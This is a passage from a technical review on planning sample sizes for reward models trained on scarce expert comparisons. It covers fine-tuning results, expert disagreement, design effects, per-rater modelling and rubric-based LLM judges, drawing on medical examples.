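Tao, Du and Li (2025), in *Limited Preference Data?*, compared three ways to train a reward model from Llama 3.1, an open language model with eight billion parameters: full fine-tuning, LoRA and a small neural network trained on frozen features. They used 1,000 comparisons from each of two public datasets, one of conversations and the other of summaries of Reddit posts. To test a reward model, they had it pick the best of 16 answers to each prompt and then scored its picks with a stronger reward model. They also enlarged the training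 data up to eightfold with new answers that Llama generated and an existing reward model ranked.

| Data and method | 1,000 comparisons | Enlarged 2× | Enlarged 4× | Enlarged 8× |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations, full fine-tuning | 1.49 | 1.57 | 1.78 | 1.93 |
| Conversations, LoRA | 1.28 | 1.48 | 1.52 | 1.61 |
| Conversations, frozen features | 1.43 | 1.51 | 1.62 | 1.73 |
| Summaries, full fine-tuning | 0.69 | 0.84 | 0.97 | 1.23 |
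| Summaries, LoRA | 0.57 | 0.87 | 0.92 | 1.15 |
| Summaries, frozen features | 0.78 | 0.94 | 1.02 | 1.11 |

The scores have no natural unit, so they are useful only for comparing results within a dataset. On the summaries, frozen features did best with 1,000 comparisons, and full fine-tuning overtook them only at the largest size. On the conversations, full fine-tuning led from the start, and its lead grew.

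In a further test with only 100 comparisons, the average score was 0.68. This test apparently used the conversation data, on which frozen features reached 1.43 with 1,000 comparisons. Scores rose with more data, which would not have happened if the models had been guessing. Llama 3.1 therefore seems to learn from far fewer comparisons than Gao and colleagues' threshold, and since it dates from 2024, current models may learn even faster.

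It is much less clear how much any one model might differ from these averages. Tao and colleagues report a spread only for their own data-augmentation method, whose scores varied by 0.03 to 0.12 over three runs. If ordinary fine-tuning varies as much, the difference between 1.49 and 1.43 could easily be due to chance. They did not measure calibration.

In a specialist domain, even a few thousand comparisons can give only modest results. In *GFRIEND*, Zhao, Bai and Zhao (2025) built a medical dataset from an online consultation service. It was mostly limited to one specialty or disease area and had 3,000 comparisons for training and 500 for testing. A Bradley–Terry reward model based on Llama 3 correctly predicted 68% of the test verdicts, with a margin of error of about four points.

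They then trained the same language model to write out its reasoning before choosing an answer. For each comparison it wrote several judgments, and training favoured those that agreed with the recorded verdict. Accuracy rose to 83%, a large gain from the same 3,000 comparisons, but this result comes from a single small test set. Oddly, removing either of the method's two main components cut accuracy to between 66% and 68%, no better than the Bradley–Terry model.

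Zhao and colleagues also trained Bradley–Terry models on 3,000 general comparisons and tested them on other public datasets. On two of these, accuracy was between 44% and 47% for all four language models they tried, below the 50% expected from guessing. Either the setup was faulty or the models had learned preferences that tended to favor the wrong response on new data.

A robotics experiment shows how the second of these can happen. Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback*, trained reward models to prefer robot movements that handle the larger of two cubes. In each task's training data, the larger cube always had the same colour. A standard model trained on two tasks, with 1,000 comparisons for each, predicted 95% of new verdicts on picking up a cube when the colours stayed the same, but only 60% after the researchers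 swapped them. A version trained only on picking up a cube, using camera images, fell from 83% to 17%, so it was mostly choosing by colour.

| Comparisons per task | Standard model, colours swapped | Model also given reasons, colours swapped |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 57% | 73% |
| 500 | 63% | 82% |
| 1,000 | 60% | 82% |
| 2,000 | 69% | 91% |

Ten times as much data raised the standard model's accuracy by only 12 points, because each new comparison had the same flaw. Adding a written reason ("the cube is larger") helped far more, and reasons for a quarter of the comparisons were enough for 78% accuracy. These figures are averages from experiments with simulated robots, simulated verdicts and a small trained network, and Hwang and colleagues don't report the spread. But expert comparisons could have the same flaw. If the better answers in a small dataset all come from one language model, the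 reward model may learn to recognise that model's style.

### Do flexible models need more data?

In medicine, more flexible models usually need more data. Van der Ploeg, Austin and Steyerberg (2014), in *Modern modelling techniques are data hungry*, compared logistic regression with more flexible methods on simulated data based on three groups of patients. Logistic regression gave stable results with about 20 to 50 events per variable. Even with more than 200 events per variable, neural networks and random forests were unstable and looked much better on their training data than on new patients. Christodoulou, Ma and colleagues (2019) later reviewed 71 studies in *A systematic review shows no performance benefit of machine learning over logistic regression for clinical prediction models*. In the comparisons least prone to bias, the flexible methods did no better than logistic regression on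 average.

The parallel with reward models is weaker than it looks, because a medical neural network usually starts from random weights. It has to learn from patient data that, say, a high heart rate matters more when blood pressure is low. A pretrained language model has already been trained on a great deal of text about dosing, guidelines and contraindications, so the expert's verdicts only have to teach it which of these make one answer better. Tao and colleagues' results fit this view, since a small network on frozen features performed nearly as well as full fine-tuning with 1,000 comparisons.

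Pretraining is likely to help least in the rarest fields, where there is little text to learn from. It also doesn't guarantee good calibration. A pretrained model can correctly define a contraindication and still greatly overestimate the probability that an expert will prefer the answer that mentions one. On the summaries, full fine-tuning needed more data before it outperformed frozen features, which is roughly what the medical studies would suggest.

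### Getting more from each comparison

The developer can choose which pairs the experts see. In the formula for h, a comparison adds most when the two answers differ a lot on the features and the verdict is hard to predict. The factor q(1 − q) is 0.25 when experts are equally likely to prefer either answer and about 0.05 when they have a 95% chance of preferring one. Shen, Sun and Ton compare this to chess, where a game between a world champion and a beginner reveals little about either player's skill. They tested eight ways of choosing pairs with three language models. Two methods based on classical experimental design, applied to the last layer, performed best and most consistently.

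Recording how long the expert takes on each comparison requires almost no extra effort. People tend to decide faster when their preference is strong, and *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) uses this to learn how far apart two answers' scores should be, as well as which should be higher. It ranks each person's comparisons from fastest to slowest and trains the model to give the faster ones larger score gaps. In simulations, it matched a standard Bradley–Terry model with 61% to 83% of the data. At that rate, 300 timed comparisons would be worth roughly 360 to 490 untimed ones. However, the simulated times were designed to reflect preference strength, and that signal would be weaker if an expert were slow because the answers were long.

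Tao and colleagues' augmentation method creates near-copies of the answers by compressing each answer's features and adding a little random noise. It then pairs copies of winning answers with copies of losing ones. When the data was enlarged eightfold, the score on the conversations rose from 1.43 to 2.20. The copies contain no new expert judgment, so n is still 1,000 in any sample-size calculation. They may also make overconfidence worse, because a verdict that could have gone either way now appears many times, always with the same winner.

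### A planning simulation

A developer can plan for a fine-tuned model by simulating the whole study in advance, as Riley and colleagues recommend for clinical models. The developer doesn't need to count parameters, because they fit the real model in each simulated study. The steps below adapt Riley and colleagues' framework using parts of the setups from Gao and colleagues and Kaufmann and colleagues. Nobody appears to have tested the combination on a real specialist domain.

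1. Choose a stand-in expert, such as a large reward model, that can score any answer.
2. Rescale its score gaps until its verdicts are as predictable as the real experts' are likely to be. Gaps with a standard deviation of 1, for example, give a best possible log loss of about 0.60.
3. Collect a few thousand answers to realistic questions, and keep some questions aside for testing.
4. Draw n comparisons in the same pattern as the planned study, and let chance decide each verdict according to the stand-in's probability. Gao and colleagues' rule that the higher score always wins would make the verdicts too consistent.
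5. Fine-tune the reward model exactly as planned, including any early stopping or choice of learning rate, with a new random seed.
6. Measure accuracy, log loss and calibration slope on the test questions. *From Approximation to Emergence* recommends checking downstream behaviour as well, which here could mean the stand-in's score for the answers that the model picks from batches of 16.
7. Repeat steps 4 to 6 at least 100 times, then try other values of n and other stand-ins.

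The figure to plan with is the share of runs that meet the developer's standard, such as a calibration slope between 0.85 and 1.15. An estimate of 80% has a margin of error of about eight percentage points with 100 runs and about 2.5 with 1,000.

Results vary between runs because each run uses different comparisons and a different random seed. Training several models on the same comparisons with different seeds shows how much of the variation comes from the seed. If most of it does, averaging the scores of several models should help, and this requires no expert time. If the variation comes mainly from the comparisons, the developer needs more of them.

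Fine-tuning needs only modest computing time. In one of Tao and colleagues' experiments, with roughly 8,000 pairs and an eight-billion-parameter model, everything except generating the answers took about 1.6 hours on one graphics processor. If the time is proportional to the amount of data, a run with 300 comparisons would take about four minutes, and 100 runs at each of five similar sizes would take about 30 hours. Runs with frozen features would be much faster.

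### When the stand-in is too easy to learn

The main weakness of this plan is the stand-in. If it is a language model, it was probably trained on much of the same text as the reward model and represents answers in a similar way, so the reward model may be able to learn its preferences from very few examples. Gao and colleagues raise a related concern, that their results might not carry over to real settings because reward models are substantially correlated with one another. A surgeon may reject an answer because of something she has seen in the operating theatre that nobody has written down. No stand-in built from text would do that, so a simulation based on one will tend to underestimate n.

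A stand-in from a different family of models should be harder for the reward model to copy. The stand-in could also be given information that the reward model never sees, such as the patient's full record or a specialist's reference answer, so that some of its verdicts depend on that information. How the stand-in chooses between answers is also a guess. Kaufmann and colleagues simulated choices using both Bradley–Terry and a psychological model in which evidence builds up until the person decides, and set both to an error rate of about 8%. Specialists comparing two competent answers will probably be much less predictable.

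The developer can check the simulation against the first real verdicts. Suppose the simulation predicts 68% accuracy after training on 300 comparisons, but a model trained on 300 real ones gets only 58% of another 300 right. The test's margin of error is between five and six points, so the stand-in was probably too easy, and the developer should make it harder and rerun the simulation. With only 100 test comparisons, the margin would be about ten points, and the gap could be due to chance.

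## How does disagreement among experts change the number needed?

If one surgeon prefers answer A and another prefers answer B, a reward model given only the answers can't predict both choices. Disagreement therefore limits how low the log loss can go, and the shrinkage formula requires more comparisons when log loss is higher. Because experts disagree, a developer also has to decide whether a second expert should judge the same pair or a new one.

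### Where physicians disagree

The most detailed evidence comes from HealthBench. Borgohain and Mariathas analysed 60,896 of its pass/fail judgments, in which 186 physicians graded AI answers to health questions. The physicians were split in 22.5% of cases, where a case is one answer graded on one criterion.

In a model with an effect for each physician and each criterion, differences in how strict the physicians were explained 2.4% of the variance in the verdicts, and differences between criteria explained 15.8%. Neither explained the remaining 81.8%.

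The leftover 81.8% is only partly disagreement. The model has no term for the individual case, so this share also includes differences between good and bad answers that every physician would recognise. Two physicians who grade the same case disagree about 22% of the time. Half of that rate, 0.11, is the average variance within a case. The total variance is 0.18, so disagreement accounts for roughly 60% of it.

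Borgohain and Mariathas had little success explaining the disagreement. Removing the votes of the seven most unusual graders lowered the disagreement rate by only 0.06 percentage points, and no two specialties differed reliably. Their best attempt to predict disagreement from features such as the answer's length reached a c-statistic of 0.58, barely better than chance. A developer therefore can't count on predicting which cases will need a second opinion.

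Missing information was one of the few factors that helped explain why graders disagreed. For 8,526 cases, HealthBench records whether physicians considered the question uncertain, and why. The graders disagreed on 13.2% of cases with no uncertainty, 13.4% of those where the only uncertainty was true medical ambiguity, and 28.0% of those where the question lacked context or was unclear. Developers can respond by giving experts the patient's age, history and test results before asking for a verdict. The gain may be modest, because these categories explain only about 3% of the variation in disagreement.

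### From agreement to sample size

Suppose that, in every pair, each expert has the same probability q of choosing the more popular answer. Two experts agree if they both choose it or both reject it, so

agreement = q² + (1 − q)²

If experts agree 60% of the time, q is 72%. The best a model can then do is predict 72% for the more popular answer, which gives an average log loss of 0.590. Converting this to R² and applying the shrinkage formula gives the smallest possible sample. The table shows new calculations for ten parameters and a shrinkage factor of 0.9.

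| Agreement between two experts | Chance that an expert picks the more popular answer | Best possible log loss | Comparisons needed, at best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 85% | 0.416 | 157 |
| 60% | 72% | 0.590 | 429 |
| 55% | 66% | 0.642 | 880 |

A fall in agreement from 60% to 55% doubles the number of comparisons. These are minimums because a real model will predict worse than a perfect one. The figure of 157 is especially likely to be too low. The separate criterion on optimism in model fit raises it to 199, and Pavlou and colleagues' correction for strong models would raise it to about 235. A monitor still needs the 588 comparisons that the average-error criterion requires, however well the experts agree.

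The numbers are too high because they assume that all pairs are equally hard. If experts always agree on a fifth of pairs and choose at random on the rest, overall agreement is still 60%, but a model that could tell the two groups apart would need only about 320 comparisons.

HealthBench reported agreement of between 55% and 75%, and the table uses that range only as an illustration. HealthBench physicians grade single answers against written criteria, and 77% of their verdicts are passes. Two physicians who passed answers at random at that rate would agree about 65% of the time, compared with 50% for two who picked at random between answers A and B.

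Fewer studies measure agreement on comparisons directly. *MedSonor* (2026), which describes a medical language model that works with audio, had six physicians compare the same 18 pairs of answers. Any two physicians agreed 59.6% of the time, with a 95% interval from 46.0% to 73.8%. The formula doesn't strictly apply here, because the physicians could declare a tie, which makes agreement harder. If it did apply, it would require about 166 comparisons at the top of the interval, while no number would be enough at the bottom, because the formula gives no signal once agreement falls to 50%. That range is too wide for planning, so a study would need far more than 18 shared pairs.

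Agreement also varies widely with the task. *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI* (Buckley, Kanjee and colleagues, 2026) reports that physicians scoring answers to clinical cases agreed between 67% and 95% of the time across five tasks. *Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) found that two experts disagreed on 50.1% of pairs in MultiPref, a general collection of comparisons. Those experts used a five-point scale, so this rate doesn't mean they were choosing at random.

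### One verdict per case or three?

A developer can reduce noise by asking three experts about each pair and keeping the majority verdict. If two experts agree on 60% of pairs, this raises the chance that the verdict matches the answer most experts prefer from 72% to 81%. The developer then needs fewer pairs, but each requires three judgments.

| Plan, at 60% agreement | Cases | Expert judgments |
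|---|---|---|
| One verdict per case | 429 | 429 |
| Three verdicts per case, keeping only the majority | about 207 | about 620 |

If cases are plentiful, one verdict per case is the better choice, because majority voting takes about 45% more expert time. Khetan and Lipton (2017), in *Learning From Noisy Singly-labeled Data*, reached the same conclusion in theory for annotators above a certain accuracy, assuming unlimited unlabelled examples. *Partial-Revelation Panel Forecasting* (2026) tested 15 budgets on collections of emotion labels and found that spreading the labels across more items gave better predictions every time. A second extra label on the same item reduced log loss by only about a third as much as the first extra label.

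When cases are scarce, taking the majority of three expert verdicts on each case can become better than taking one. Suppose hospitals have recorded only 210 cases of a rare complication. With one verdict per case, they support a reward model with four parameters, while a majority of three supports one with ten. Even when cases are plentiful, preparing them can take a lot of expert time, because an expert may have to confirm that each one is realistic. If each judgment takes ten minutes, majority voting takes less expert time overall once preparing a case takes more than about nine minutes.

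Majority voting also discards information, since it counts a 2–1 split the same as a unanimous verdict. It can make a monitor overconfident too, because the monitor learns to predict 81% for an answer that a single expert would choose only 72% of the time.

Developers can avoid both problems by keeping all three verdicts and entering each as a separate row in the regression. If the model's features captured everything that matters about a pair, 143 cases with three verdicts each would be as informative as 429 with one. Real features miss a lot, and whatever they miss about a pair affects all three verdicts on it, so the number of cases needed is above 143. A related method is to train on soft labels, which record a 2–1 split as a 67% preference. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) builds its training data this way.

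The best plan for collecting training ratings may not suit testing. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) found that, when comparing two AI systems, collecting as many as 100 ratings per item on fewer items can give more reproducible results for the same budget.

### When a few experts give all the verdicts

In a rare field, the same few people usually judge everything. One expert's verdicts tend to resemble each other, so they contain less information than the same number from different experts. Statisticians measure the loss with the design effect, the factor by which such clustering inflates the sample size. *Intraclass Correlation and Variance in the Characteristics of Primary Care Patients* gives the formula:

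design effect = 1 + (M − 1) × ICC

The design effect is 1 + (m − 1) × ICC, where m is the number of judgments per expert and ICC, the intraclass correlation, is the share of the variance that lies between experts. In HealthBench, the ICC was 0.024. If five physicians give 100 judgments each, the design effect is 1 + 99 × 0.024, or about 3.4, so their 500 judgments are worth only about 148 independent ones for estimating the average pass rate among physicians in general. If 50 physicians gave ten judgments each, the 500 would be worth about 411.

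Asking the same five physicians for more judgments soon stops helping, because their judgments can never be equivalent to more than 5/0.024, or about 208, independent ones. Estimating a 10% failure rate to within two percentage points requires 865 independent judgments, which would take at least 21 physicians. A stronger correlation lowers the limit further. *Intra-cluster correlation coefficients in adults with diabetes in primary care practices* notes that if everyone in a cluster were identical, measuring more than one of them would be pointless.

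These figures apply to pass/fail judgments. When an expert compares two answers, their general strictness cancels out because it affects both equally. Comparisons still cluster by expert if experts value different things, such as when two of the five surgeons care much more about brevity than the others do. HealthBench's 2.4% doesn't measure that kind of difference.

Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, show how the number of raters limits what a reward model can learn about a wider population. They prove a bound on the difference between a model's average loss on the training data and its average loss across all users. When there are many raters, the bound is approximately

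√(2 ln(2/δ) × (W/n + B) / m)

Here m raters judge n comparisons each, and δ is the chance that the bound fails. W is the average variance of the loss within a single rater's comparisons, and B is the variance between raters' average losses. More comparisons per rater reduce W/n, but only more raters reduce B/m. For a fixed total number of comparisons, the bound is smallest when each comparison comes from a different rater. Rearranging the formula gives the same design effect as above, with B/(W + B) as the intraclass correlation.

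A developer can't follow that advice in a field with five experts, but may not have to. If those five are the only people whose judgment matters, the developer doesn't need to generalise to anyone else. The limit matters when the five are meant to represent hundreds of colleagues.

### Error or real difference?

All these calculations treat disagreement as noise around a shared preference. On this view, experts would agree if they had full information and made no mistakes, so the developer should average out their differences. *The impact of inconsistent human annotations on AI driven clinical decision making* (Sylolypavan, Sleeman and colleagues, 2023) defines noise as "unwanted variability in judgments that should ideally be identical". The effect of missing context in HealthBench supports this view. So does a study that Borgohain and Mariathas cite, in which pathologists who looked again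 at borderline breast biopsies repeated their own diagnosis only 53% of the time.

On the other view, experts disagree because they have different priorities, and averaging hides this. *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (2026) asked 25 physicians to choose between clinical actions in 50 cases. Agreement between pairs of physicians ranged from 38% to 82%, which the paper attributes to real differences in values. Barreto and colleagues give the example of a question on which 51% of people prefer one answer and 49% the other. A single reward model that always chooses the majority's answer disappoints nearly half of them.

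Choosing experts over crowdworkers can also change the verdict. Jha looked at 2,885 MultiPref comparisons on which two experts agreed with each other and so did two crowdworkers. The two groups picked opposite winners in 9.2% of them. Both groups still ranked the six AI models in the same order, because the differences cancelled out in the averages. They may not cancel out in a reward model, which learns from each comparison, though Jha didn't test this.

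Sylolypavan and colleagues found that majority voting can produce poor models. Eleven intensive-care consultants each graded the severity of the same 60 patient records on a five-point scale, and the researchers trained a separate model on each consultant's grades. On 2,600 records from another dataset, the models' average agreement with one another was 0.255, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. No consultant's model was reliably the best, and combining all 11 by majority vote gave worse results than combining only those whose grading a model could learn to reproduce. With 60 training records, a few different grades can change a model a lot, so overfitting probably exaggerated the differences between the models.

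The two explanations call for different data, and a developer can get some idea of which applies by showing experts some pairs twice, weeks apart. HealthBench has no such repeats. Suppose experts repeat their own verdict 75% of the time but agree with each other only 60% of the time. This would mean that their differences are partly stable, and a model of one expert would need as few as 157 comparisons, all from that expert, while a pooled model would need 429. If experts contradict themselves as often as they contradict each other, separate models offer no advantage.

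### Modelling each rater

Fully separate models waste whatever the experts have in common. Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, proposes a compromise for ratings on a numerical scale, called per-rater empirical-Bayes shrinkage. It starts with a shared reward model and adjusts its score r for each rater:

predicted rating = α × r + β

The slope α allows for raters who use more or less of the scale, and the offset β for generous and harsh ones. Estimates from a few ratings are unreliable, so PEBS pulls each one towards the average for all raters. The weight on the rater's own estimate is

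ω = τ² / (τ² + V)

where τ² is how much raters truly vary and V is the uncertainty in this rater's estimate. Suppose τ² is 100 for the offset and a single rating has a random variance of 500. If a rater's first five ratings are on average 12 points above what the shared model predicts, V is 500/5 = 100 and ω is 0.5, so PEBS adds 6 points. If the average is the same after 20 ratings, ω is 0.8 and PEBS adds 9.6.

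Raj tested this on PRISM, a dataset in which people from 75 countries scored AI answers from 0 to 100. For 1,394 raters, PEBS reduced the typical prediction error from 25.5 points to 23.3, or 8.6%. Fitting each rater separately without shrinkage reduced it by 7.0%. PEBS beat the shared adjustment once a rater had given five ratings, but did worse with around three. It improved predictions for 72% of raters and worsened them for 28%.

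Like uniform shrinkage, PEBS leaves rankings unchanged as long as the slope is positive, and accuracy on pairs stayed at 68.3%. It could therefore help a monitor but not best-of-N for a single rater. PEBS also did very little for comparisons. On MultiPref, Raj's formula forecast an 18% gain, but the actual gain was 0.5%. Raj attributes the difference to the ordinal scale. Most of the benefit on PRISM came from correcting the offset, which cancels out when one person compares two answers.

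PEBS is also hard to use with only a few experts. It estimates τ² from the differences between raters, and five people give a very poor estimate. Shrinkage is strongest for experts with the fewest ratings, so it could pull the estimate for a panel's only subspecialist close to the panel average.

Barreto and colleagues' method works with comparisons and can change the ranking. They train a language model to produce a set of reward features that all raters share, and each rater has their own weight for each feature. One surgeon might give a high weight to safety warnings and another to brevity. For a new user, the developer keeps the features fixed and fits only the weights.

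The main experiments used simulated raters, each of whom liked or disliked 13 measurable properties of a text, such as its length. The training set had 60,829 comparisons. With just ten comparisons from a new simulated user, a model with 32 features predicted about 70% of that user's preferences, and the method adapted well with 30. Refitting the last layer of an ordinary reward model to the same ten comparisons did not improve it, so the gain came from distinguishing between raters during the original training.

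Fitting 32 weights at a log loss of 0.60 would take about 1,500 comparisons by the medical formula. However, the simulated users never contradicted themselves, and the experiments measured ranking accuracy, not calibration. A further test replaced the simulated users with publicly available reward models. The method matched or beat the standard approach in most cases when given 50 comparisons to adapt to each model. The results suggest that a specialist field could take features from a larger one and use its own comparisons only to fit the weights, if the larger field's raters care about the same things.

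### Separating skill from preference

Both methods treat every rater's verdict as a valid preference, but some verdicts reflect a lack of skill. *Learning from Disagreement* (Singh, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) considers what a reward model could learn when clinicians override an AI system's recommendation. In its example, the system recommends starting a heart-failure drug. An experienced doctor checks the patient's test results and accepts. A nurse practitioner who has never started a patient on the drug refers the patient to a cardiologist instead, and a third clinician accepts because she accepts nearly every recommendation. Only the experienced doctor's choice provides much evidence about whether the recommendation is right.

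If most clinicians lack the confidence to start the drug, an ordinary reward model will learn that it is a bad recommendation and stop suggesting it. Singh and colleagues call this suppression bias. Their remedy is to add each clinician's skill κ, from 0 to 1, to the Bradley–Terry model:

P(clinician prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(β₀ + β₁κ) × d))

A higher κ means the clinician's choices are more predictable, and the method also gives those choices more weight in training. With β₀ = 0.5, β₁ = 2 and a score gap d of 1, a clinician with a skill of 0.9 prefers the better option 91% of the time, and one with a skill of 0.2 prefers it 71% of the time.

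This formula doesn't fully match the heart-failure example, where unskilled clinicians are more likely than not to choose the worse option. It makes their choices less predictable, but at worst random. The extra weight on skilled clinicians has to make up for this. If 70% of clinicians override a good recommendation and 30% accept it, then in a simple weighted count each acceptance must have more than 2.3 times the weight of an override.

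Skill is also hard to measure independently. The method estimates it from how well a clinician's choices match the reward model, which learns from those same choices. Singh and colleagues propose checking the result against what later happened to patients, and warn that the method will amplify any bias the most skilled clinicians share. They have not yet published a test of the method. The method also requires clinicians whose skills differ, so it couldn't distinguish skill from preference on a panel of three equally experienced specialists.

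Their classification of overrides may be easier to apply to a small panel. A clinician may override the system because they have information about the patient that it lacks, disagree with its judgment, lack the time to act on its recommendation, have to follow a local protocol, or lack the skill to carry it out. Only disagreement with the system's judgment should change the reward model directly. The system can't observe these reasons and has to infer them from patterns in thousands of overrides. With a few hundred comparisons, a developer can ask the expert to record the reason for each verdict.

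## Can an existing model or written criteria reduce the number of judgments?

A developer with a few hundred expert comparisons can adapt a general reward model, much as medical researchers with too few patients to build a risk model can often adapt an existing one. If data from thousands of patients already established which predictors matter, the researchers need new data only to find where the model's predictions are wrong. The developer can also write down the experts' standards and have an LLM judge apply them. Both approaches replace expert judgments with knowledge from elsewhere, so the number of judgments they save depends on how well that knowledge fits the field.

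### Updating a model in small steps

Statisticians update a clinical model in steps, and each step fits more parameters to the new data. In the table, k is the number of coefficients they revise and p is the total number.

| Step | Parameters, clinical model | Equivalent for a reward model | Parameters, comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reset the intercept | 1 | Add a constant to every score | None (no effect) |
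| Rescale the slope as well | 2 | Multiply every score gap by one factor | 1 |
| Re-estimate some coefficients | 2 + k | Correct the score for k features | 1 + k |
| Re-estimate all coefficients | 1 + p | Refit the whole last layer | p, often 4,096 |

Resetting the intercept corrects the average risk. Suppose a model predicts a risk of 10% for typical patients at a new hospital, but 15% of them have the outcome. Adding 0.46 to every patient's log-odds, ln(risk/(1 − risk)), turns a risk of 10% into 15% and a risk of 50% into 61%. Rescaling the slope corrects predictions that are too extreme or too close to the average. Only the last two steps change which patients the model ranks as most at risk, and they take the most data.

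Resetting the intercept can correct a monitor that uses pass/fail judgments, but it doesn't affect comparisons, because a constant added to both scores doesn't change the difference between them. If a general monitor predicts that 2% of answers fail and the true rate in a specialty is 10%, its threshold will let too many bad answers through. Correcting this takes one new parameter, the intercept, and 139 expert judgments are enough to estimate the failure rate to within five percentage points.

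To rescale the slope, the developer runs a logistic regression with the experts' choices as the outcome and the general model's score gap as the only predictor, then multiplies every gap by the fitted coefficient. If experts prefer the higher-scoring answer 73% of the time in pairs to which the general model gives a gap of 3 (a 95% preference), the coefficient is about a third. Like uniform shrinkage, rescaling helps a monitor but not best-of-N.

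Even a single scaling factor takes many comparisons to estimate well. By this report's own calculations, if the correctly scaled gaps have a standard deviation of 1 (which makes the best possible log loss about 0.60), the factor's margin of error is about 30% with 300 comparisons and 20% with about 670. With 300 comparisons, the rescaled model has about a 68% chance of a calibration slope between 0.85 and 1.15, compared with 49% for a model with ten freely fitted weights.

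The next step keeps the general score and adds corrections for a few features that specialists treat differently:

gap = β × (general model's gap) + γ₁ × (difference in guideline citation) + γ₂ × (difference in dose accuracy)

Suppose the general model's gap is 1, only answer A cites a guideline, and the doses are equally accurate. With β = 0.6 and γ₁ = 0.8, the new gap is 0.6 × 1 + 0.8 = 1.4, which means an 80% preference for A. The developer can apply a ridge penalty to the γ weights alone. If the data contain little information about a feature, the penalty shrinks its correction towards zero and the model falls back on the general model's ranking. A model built from scratch would fall back on a 50% preference for either answer.

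The number of comparisons these corrections need depends on how wrong the general model is. Suppose four corrections would reduce the log loss on new pairs from 0.65 to 0.60. The shrinkage formula, applied to the corrections alone, gives about 360 comparisons. If they would only reduce it from 0.60 to 0.58, the formula gives about 900. Small faults therefore take more comparisons to correct, and a developer with 300 should probably not try to correct them. Refitting the whole last layer isn't feasible with only hundreds of comparisons unless a strong penalty or early stopping keeps the weights close to the general model's.

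### Do general preferences carry over?

Updating a general reward model works only if it already ranks specialist answers reasonably well. In *Everyone Deserves a Reward*, an early study of customised reward models, Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2023) first trained a model on fewer than 200,000 general comparisons, then continued with comparisons from one domain. Real specialist preferences were scarce, so they had ChatGPT answer 13,000 questions as a practitioner in each of four domains (academia, business, entertainment, and literature and art). For each domain, they treated that domain's answer as better than the other answers to the same question.

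More varied general data and additional training to imitate the preferred answers helped the customised models keep their general ability. But a model can pass this test by distinguishing an academic style from a business style, even if it can't identify the correct answer. The dataset also had 52,000 comparisons, far more than a rare field could supply.

Le, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, tested reward models on new sets of preferences without updating them. They used three public datasets about helpfulness and three about harmlessness. The table gives the accuracy of an eight-billion-parameter Llama model on the helpfulness datasets.

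| Training data | Tested on HelpSteer3 | Tested on Anthropic Helpful | Tested on UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 79.3% | 61.0% | 73.5% |
| Anthropic Helpful | 67.8% | 72.6% | 71.5% |
| UltraFeedback | 71.3% | 64.7% | 77.3% |

Training on a different dataset from the same category lowered accuracy by an average of 5.2 percentage points across both categories and two model families. In the worst case in the table, accuracy fell by almost 12 points to 61%. The datasets differ in answer length and in who labelled them (GPT-4 supplied UltraFeedback's ratings), so the cause of the drop isn't clear. None covers a specialist field, which could differ more from general chat than these datasets do from one another.

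The same experiments suggest that labels from the wrong population do more harm than labels from a weaker judge. Le and colleagues also trained the large models on labels from a much smaller model that had learned from the original labels. On unfamiliar datasets, performance fell by another 1.15 points on average. Penalising changes to the large models' internal representations of each response reduced that extra drop to 0.23 points, but most of the drop from changing datasets remained.

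*ClinAlign* (Lyu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides a more direct test in medicine. Three physicians compared the two answers to each of 7,034 medical questions taken from general preference datasets. A physician's choice matched the original label 60% to 64% of the time. All three physicians agreed on 55.2% of pairs and split two to one on the rest, so two physicians agreed about 70% of the time on average. If all pairs were equally hard, the original label would match the answer most physicians prefer about 69% of the time, and a single physician's choice would match it about 82% of the time.

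General preferences are therefore a useful starting point for everyday medical questions, but they are probably much less useful for questions about rare surgical complications, which most people can't judge.

### Extracting criteria from 70 comparisons

An LLM judge can compare answers without any training on comparisons, and a rubric can tell it what to look for. Xie, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *From Implicit Weights to Explicit Rubrics*, extract the rubric from a small set of comparisons. Their method, known as Auto-Rubric, has four steps:

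1. A language model reads a question, two answers and the verdict, and writes criteria that explain why the preferred answer is better.
2. It judges the pair again using these criteria. If it picks the wrong answer, it revises them and tries again, up to ten times. On HelpSteer3, whose labels come from people, 86% of the criteria led to the right answer at first and 96% did after revision.
3. After every ten pairs, the method pools the new criteria with those it has kept and removes near-duplicates. It stops when two batches in a row add almost nothing new.
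4. The model arranges the remaining criteria under five themes, such as factual accuracy and compliance with the user's requirements, each with specific checks.

To find duplicates, the method turns each criterion into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It then measures how much ground a set of m criteria covers by its coding rate:

coding rate = ½ ln det(I + EᵀE / (ε²m))

The columns of E are the vectors, I is the identity matrix, and ε is a tolerance, which Xie and colleagues set to 0.5. If every vector has length 1, a single criterion has a coding rate of 0.80. Adding an exact copy leaves the rate at 0.80, while adding a criterion with an unrelated meaning (a perpendicular vector) raises it to 1.10. At each step, the method adds the criterion that raises the rate most. On HelpSteer3, it stopped after 70 pairs, with about 60 criteria.

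Xie and colleagues tested the result on RewardBench 2, a benchmark of general questions about facts, instructions, mathematics and safety.

| Judge | No criteria | Criteria from 70 pairs | Existing hand-written prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 74.37% | 80.91% | 78.93% |
| Qwen3-32B | 75.55% | 82.27% | 83.22% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86.70% | 86.90% | 84.99% |

The score of 80.91% is higher than the 78.20% of a Skywork-Reward-V2 model built on the same Qwen3-8B and trained on 26 million pairs. However, the same judge scored only 6.54 points lower without the rubric, so most of its performance came from the underlying model. The hand-written prompt used none of the 70 pairs, yet it produced most of that gain with the smaller judge and scored higher than the learned criteria with the larger one. A Skywork model built on Llama scored 86.50%, higher than either Qwen judge.

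The rubric did have some advantages. The smaller judge's score had a standard deviation of only 0.38 points over five runs with different samples of comparisons. Replacing the rubric in the prompt with five example comparisons lowered the score to 72.57%, so an LLM judge may not work out the experts' standards from a few examples.

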